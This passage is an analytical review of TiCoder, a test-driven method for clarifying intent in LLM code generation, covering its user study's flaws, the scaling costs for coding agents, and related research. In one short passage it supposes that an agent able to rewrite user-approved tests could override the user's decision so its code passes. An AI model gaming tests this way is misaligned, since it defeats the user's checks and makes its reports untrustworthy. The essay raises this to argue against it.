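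If no candidate returns 3, the list will be empty and the user will at least know that something is wrong. If a faulty candidate returns 3, the user will see a plausible program that passes the test they approved. They may keep that test and later use it to reject correct code.

More questions also mean more chances to make such a mistake. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the correct programs remain is then 81% after two questions and only 59% after five. The benchmark scores kept rising up to the fifth question because the simulated user never made a mistake. For real users, the best number of questions could be lower.

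For this reason, Fakhoury and colleagues call an option to skip a test "imperative". Skipping, like answering "undefined", would remove no candidates, so an unsure user would lose the benefit of one question but wouldn't risk discarding the correct program. The assistants in the study required a definite answer. But skipping only helps people who know they are unsure, and those who wrote 3 may have been confident. A question that offered both 0 and 3 might have made them reread the task.

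### Weaknesses in the design

Unlike the others, people who answered questions saw tests and had fewer candidates to choose from, so the study can't separate these two effects. Choosing at random from five programs gives a 20% chance of success, while choosing from three or four gives 25% to 33%. That difference alone is much too small to explain a rise from 0.40 to 0.84, but a shorter list also leaves more time to examine each program. A fourth group that saw the tests and still had all five candidates would have helped to show how much the tests contributed.

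Discarding programs is TiCoder's purpose, so it is reasonable to count both benefits in its favor. But in this study the researchers controlled how much the questions would discard, by choosing tests that caught one or two of the faulty programs. No participant got a useless question, like the one about the empty list. But a test that splits a large set of candidates evenly would remove far more than two programs, so the limit may also have reduced TiCoder's benefit in the study.

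The researchers also made sure that one of the five candidates was correct. In real use, a model may fail to write any correct program, and the user then has to notice that every remaining suggestion is wrong. The study didn't examine whether approved tests help people notice this or give them false confidence.

The wording of the tasks also limits the findings. Instead of MBPP's ambiguous description of LowerUnderscore, participants read that the string "consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined with a single underscore", which rules out `"aa_bb_cc"`. They could also ask the interviewer about the instructions. Fakhoury and colleagues chose this design to approximate a user who clearly understands what they want. The study therefore measures how well people check code against a known intent, and provides much less evidence about whether questions help people discover or express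 an intent that their request left unclear.

In the study's FirstMissing task, 3 was a mistake because the instructions were to start from 0. A real user who wrote 3 might actually want 3, having never thought about 0 when making the request. TiCoder would then be right to discard the programs that return 0. Researchers would have to let participants bring their own programming problems in order to tell a mistake from an unexpected intent.

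The published averages don't fit the stated design either. If 15 people had used each assistant once, the share of correct judgements would be a multiple of 1/15, such as 0.80 or 0.87, but not the reported 0.84. The figures fit 6 correct judgements out of 15 without questions, 11 out of 13 in pass/fail mode and 11 out of 17 in output mode, if the last two shares were cut off after two decimals instead of rounded. The average times for the two modes, 284.15 and 253.88 seconds, also fit 13 and 17 tasks timed in whole seconds. The three groups add up to 45 completed tasks, which matches 15 people doing three tasks each.

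These group sizes are inferred from the averages; Fakhoury and colleagues don't report them. Their account of the errors supports the inference. Half of the people who did FirstMissing in output mode gave a wrong output, so that group can't have had five people. If it had six, three of them failed. One wrong answer on LowerUnderscore and two wrong choices of program on MaxProduct bring the total to six failures out of 17, as the average implies. On this count, four of the six failures in output mode began with a wrong answer to a test.

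If the inference is right, at least two participants never used the pass/fail assistant. This wouldn't overturn the main result, because the regression can handle groups of unequal size. But the result is based on few observations. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 11 out of 13 versus 6 out of 15. Unlike the regression, this test doesn't account for the same people appearing in both groups. The advantage of pass/fail mode is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

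### Lahiri's 2026 summary of the study

Lahiri described the study on his Microsoft research group's blog in March 2026, and again in *Intent Formalization*, as a small controlled study with "15 professional developers". Fakhoury and colleagues call them "15 programmers" in the journal paper's abstract, which is more accurate. The paper's participant table lists six people from industry and nine from academia. The text gives ten PhD students among all 18 recruits, one more than the table allows, but on either count most of the 15 were not professional developers.

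Lahiri also writes that developers judged code correctly "roughly twice as often" with TiCoder, and gives p < 0.001 where the paper has p = 0.001. The doubling is right for pass/fail mode, but in output mode the improvement was about 1.6 times and not statistically significant. His summary leaves out the people who answered tests wrongly. He lists among the findings that approved tests "persisted as regression tests", which programmers rerun after changing code to check that it still works. But the participants never changed any code, so the study couldn't show whether the tests were useful for this.

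Lahiri's last finding is that most participants preferred TiCoder. The journal paper doesn't report this result, and neither does the abstract of *Exploring the Effectiveness of LLM based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, a poster that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues presented at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering. The researchers may well have asked participants which assistant they liked best and left the answers out of the paper. But without the question or the number of people who preferred each assistant, the claimed majority adds little to the evidence from the accuracy scores and workload ratings.

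## Using clarifying tests for larger programs and coding agents

All the TiCoder experiments used short functions, which a model can write a hundred times and a person can often check with one example. Most software is harder to generate and check, and Lahiri points out that real programs have side effects, changing state and complex dependencies. Coding agents, which plan, write and test code largely on their own, now build whole features from a brief request. Clarifying tests can help at this scale only if candidate programs don't take too much time or computing power to generate and run, and if a short test can capture behaviour the user can judge.

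### What a hundred candidates cost

With 100 candidates and 50 tests, each benchmark problem required up to 5,000 test runs. These take little time if the function finishes in milliseconds. But if each run took ten seconds because it had to start a web server and fill a database, 5,000 runs would need almost 14 hours of computing time. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that running the tests might not scale to complex code.

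Generating the candidates also takes more computation, because an agent has to read existing code before adding to it. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for mini-SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as it filled in single missing functions in Python projects. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, each function took about 32 model calls and 390,000 input tokens (word fragments). At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would take 39 million input tokens before the user saw a question. Reusing stored input would reduce the computation, as would generating fewer candidates, but then there would be fewer readings of the request to compare.

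Larger programs also leave more choices open. A feature with ten independent yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible interpretations, and 100 candidate programs cover fewer than a tenth of them. About seven questions that each rule out half the candidates would leave only one, and TiCoder would then have nothing to compare, even if several choices were still unsettled. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use a method much like TiCoder's but avoid this problem by generating new programs after every answer and keeping those that pass the tests so far, which adds computation to each question.

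In a large program, clarifying tests make more sense for small parts whose exact behaviour matters, such as a function that parses dates or calculates a discount, than for the whole feature.

### Tests that a person can judge

A model can easily propose that the 100th prime number is 541, but most people couldn't confirm it without a computer. Fakhoury and colleagues use the 100th prime as an example of a question that a user may be unable to answer in a reasonable time. Asking for the fifth prime would be much easier and might expose the same bug. TiCoder's discrimination score has no way to prefer the easier question, because it only considers how evenly a test splits the candidates. Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness as

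U(q) = EIG(q) − c(q),

where EIG(q) is the information they expect from the answer and c(q) is the cost of answering. In their experiments they treated the cost as constant, so they didn't test whether the correction helps.

Tests of larger programs are often hard to judge because they need a lot of setup. Suppose an agent is adding access rules to a website that manages papers submitted to a conference. A test of who may see a paper has to create authors and reviewers, assign the reviewers to papers, request a page as one of these users and check the response. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) uses this website to illustrate a programming assistant called Aporia. People who tried early versions found full tests overwhelming, so Aporia puts a one-line summary of inputs and outputs above each test. The summary is easier to check, but anyone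 who reads only the summary has to trust that the code below matches it.

State and side effects also make candidates harder to compare. Each candidate needs its own fresh copy of the database, or the first one to run will change the results of the next. It also has to run somewhere it can't send real emails or delete real files. Concurrency, where several operations run at once, is harder still, since the same program may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. TiCoder could then discard a correct program because of unlucky timing. Repeated runs would reduce this risk but require more computation.

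### When every candidate makes the same mistake

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, one user may want `[1,2,3,4]`, which keeps one copy of each number, while another may want `[1,3,4]`, which drops every number that was repeated. A typical model response keeps one copy of each.

If all 100 candidates do that, they return the same output for this list. Any test that uses the list then scores 0, and the ranking gives TiCoder no reason to ask about it. If one candidate follows the other reading, the test scores 1/99, or about 0.01. It ranks below any test that splits the candidates more evenly, even one about a detail the user cares less about. With a limit of one question, the user would probably never see the test.

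More questions improve the odds, because correct answers eliminate other candidates but never a fully correct one. If each question eliminates half of the remaining others, about three of the original 99 are left after five questions, and the test that reveals the rare reading scores about 1/3. But this only works if the candidates disagree about enough other things and the rare candidate is right about all of them.

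The sample may also contain no candidate that follows the intended reading. If each of n candidates independently has a probability p of following it, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, 100 candidates all miss the intended reading about 37% of the time, and the ten that Microsoft's release requests by default all miss it about 90% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance of including it would take 299 candidates.

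Mitsui (2026) reports in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that Richter and Papadakis found models settled on a single wrong interpretation for 3% of HumanEval problems, 10 to 16% of MBPP problems and 18 to 32% of problems in LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark. Making the requests vaguer raised the rate by up to 5.5 times. TiCoder is therefore most likely to miss a shared misreading on the hard, vague requests where users most need to be asked.

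One remedy is to make the candidates more varied. Kobalczyk and colleagues had models play a guessing game about animals and asked them for a "diverse, and representative" set of guesses. This raised the researchers' measure of diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 for sets of ten, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for sets of thirty. Using several models may help more. Mitsui cites a study of ambiguous requests in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for programs from different models. Each of TiCoder's benchmark runs used candidates from only one model.

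Mitsui has a model list the choices that a request leaves open. For each choice, the model writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point, so the method doesn't rely on candidates happening to disagree. The software then looks for an input on which the two programs give different results. The user picks the result they want, and the software stores the choice as a test. Mitsui tried this with two models on 40 tasks, each with one deliberately unsettled choice. With each model, the software found an input that separated the two readings for 92.5% of the tasks. The stored test captured the intended choice for 85% of the tasks with one model and 90% with the other.

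Deciding what to ask is the difficulty with this method. When models reviewed the requirements for ambiguities, they found the planted one in all 30 reviews. But a typical review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the planted ambiguity. Mitsui didn't compare the method with TiCoder, whose score can at least be used to choose among many questions.

Fakhoury and colleagues reply that TiCoder can still be valuable when the candidates all behave alike, because the user receives tests that document what the code does and can catch mistakes in later edits. This is convincing for their example, in which all the candidates are correct. When the candidates are all wrong in the same way, the tests help only if one of them shows the mistaken behaviour and the user notices. A user who saw `[1,2,3,4]` as the proposed output might well realise that they wanted `[1,3,4]`.

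### Lahiri's case for checkable intent

In the March 2026 essay, Lahiri argues that agents make this kind of checking more important. Earlier assistants suggested a few lines at a time, and the programmer read each suggestion before accepting it. Now people may accept a whole feature without reading the code. Lahiri concludes that the only safeguard able to keep up with agents is a statement of intent that a machine can check.

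Tests take the least work and can be written in any programming language, but they check only the inputs someone thought to include. A contract is a condition that the program checks whenever it runs. For the stricter reading of the duplicates request, the contract would require the result to contain exactly the numbers that appear once in the original list. Proofs cover every possible input, but they need a language built for verification, such as Dafny, and a much more detailed specification.

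Stronger statements are also harder for people to judge. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the shared elements of two lists, which required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check against concrete examples exposed the gap. Even teams that have the resources for contracts or proofs can therefore use tests to check whether a formal statement means what they think it means.

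Lahiri concedes that TiCoder is far from a general solution. Sampling many candidates takes a lot of computation for large blocks of code. Most software development also changes existing programs, so the user's intent includes what should stay the same. For example, adding a cache, which stores results to avoid repeating work, should leave every output unchanged, so a test that checks only outputs can't show whether the agent added one. Lahiri also thinks users on real projects need more than tests to approve or reject, including plain-language explanations and some indication of the model's confidence.

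People who don't read code may not read tests either, which is a harder problem for the argument. In TiCoder's user study, two short tests for one function reduced mental effort, but at that rate a feature with fifty functions would need a hundred tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with asking users to approve every test, to see how many interruptions the prevented errors justify.

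### Agents that write and run their own tests

Letting the agent do the testing avoids these interruptions. TDD-Agent, which Yu and colleagues built, writes tests for a missing function before writing the function. It then runs the tests and revises the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tried it on 455 functions from eight Python projects and scored the results with the projects' own tests, which the agent couldn't see. With GPT-5-mini, it completed 78% of the functions correctly, compared with 61% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were 91% and 84%, and with a smaller Qwen model, they were 59% and 53%.

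Those gains are substantial and required no questions to the user. But in most of the remaining failures, the code passed the agent's own tests and failed the project's. The agent had checked its code against its own understanding of the task, which was incomplete or wrong. Some of these failures were probably ordinary oversights that better tests would have caught, so they don't show how often asking the user would have helped.

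Mitsui provides more direct evidence on unclear requests. Three models wrote a total of 600 test suites for the 40 tasks with an unsettled choice, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish the two readings of the request.

An agent can use both self-testing and clarifying tests, as long as it treats them differently. TDD-Agent did better when it could revise its own tests. With GPT-5-mini, freezing them reduced its score from 78% to about 70%. An agent needs to be able to revise the tests it writes because some of them are wrong. But if it could also rewrite a test that the user had approved, it could override the user's decision just to get its code to pass. Approved tests should therefore stay fixed unless the user changes them.

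### Agents that ask in plain language

An agent can also ask the user directly what they meant. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 real problem reports from Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, leaving out important details. A second copy of GPT-4o, which had the full report, played the user and answered the agent's questions.

When the researchers required agents to ask questions, success rates were up to 74% higher than with the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but the extra questions helped little. The Claude Sonnet models did well partly because they explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

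The agents were much worse at recognising when to ask. With a neutral instruction that allowed questions, Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened reports. A stronger instruction reduced that to 18%, and Sonnet 4 then asked unnecessary questions about 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions that left the choice to the agent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The simulated user was more cooperative than many real people would be.

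Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that workflows like TiCoder's can burden users. However, their own agents asked several questions per task, and a written reply takes more effort than a yes or no. Plain-language questions are useful because they can raise issues that no candidate program reveals, and because one answer can settle many cases at once. But the model may misinterpret the answer, whereas an approved test needs no interpretation.

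Aporia combines the two. It asks yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether authors should see who reviewed their paper. The user can add a comment, for instance that reviewers shouldn't see the authors' names either. Aporia turns each decision into a set of tests and runs them when the agent writes the feature. Kasibatla and colleagues contrast this with TiCoder, which works on individual functions. In their study, 14 programmers added features to an existing program with Aporia and with an ordinary planning agent. They understood the finished code more accurately when they used Aporia.

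That is the closest evidence so far that clarifying questions backed by tests can work beyond single functions, but it doesn't show that TiCoder's way of finding questions would, because Aporia generates its questions from the goal and the existing code without comparing a large set of candidate programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues provide some support for comparing candidates. In their coding experiment, where the questions were tests, choosing tests by how they split a sample of programs led to more accurate code than using the first test the model suggested. The advantage was smaller for more capable models. None of these experiments compared clarifying tests with plain-language questions on the same tasks.

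### Use outside the laboratory

TiCoder's developers have not reported a field study or named a product that uses the method. In the 2024 journal paper, Fakhoury and colleagues left a study of programmers at work and tests on more realistic benchmarks to future work. Lahiri's 2026 essay still relies on the study with 15 participants. Microsoft Research lists TiCoder among the results of a project on trusted AI agents for programming, without mentioning a product. Companies may use similar techniques without publishing about them, but a team that wanted to adopt TiCoder today would have to run its own trial.
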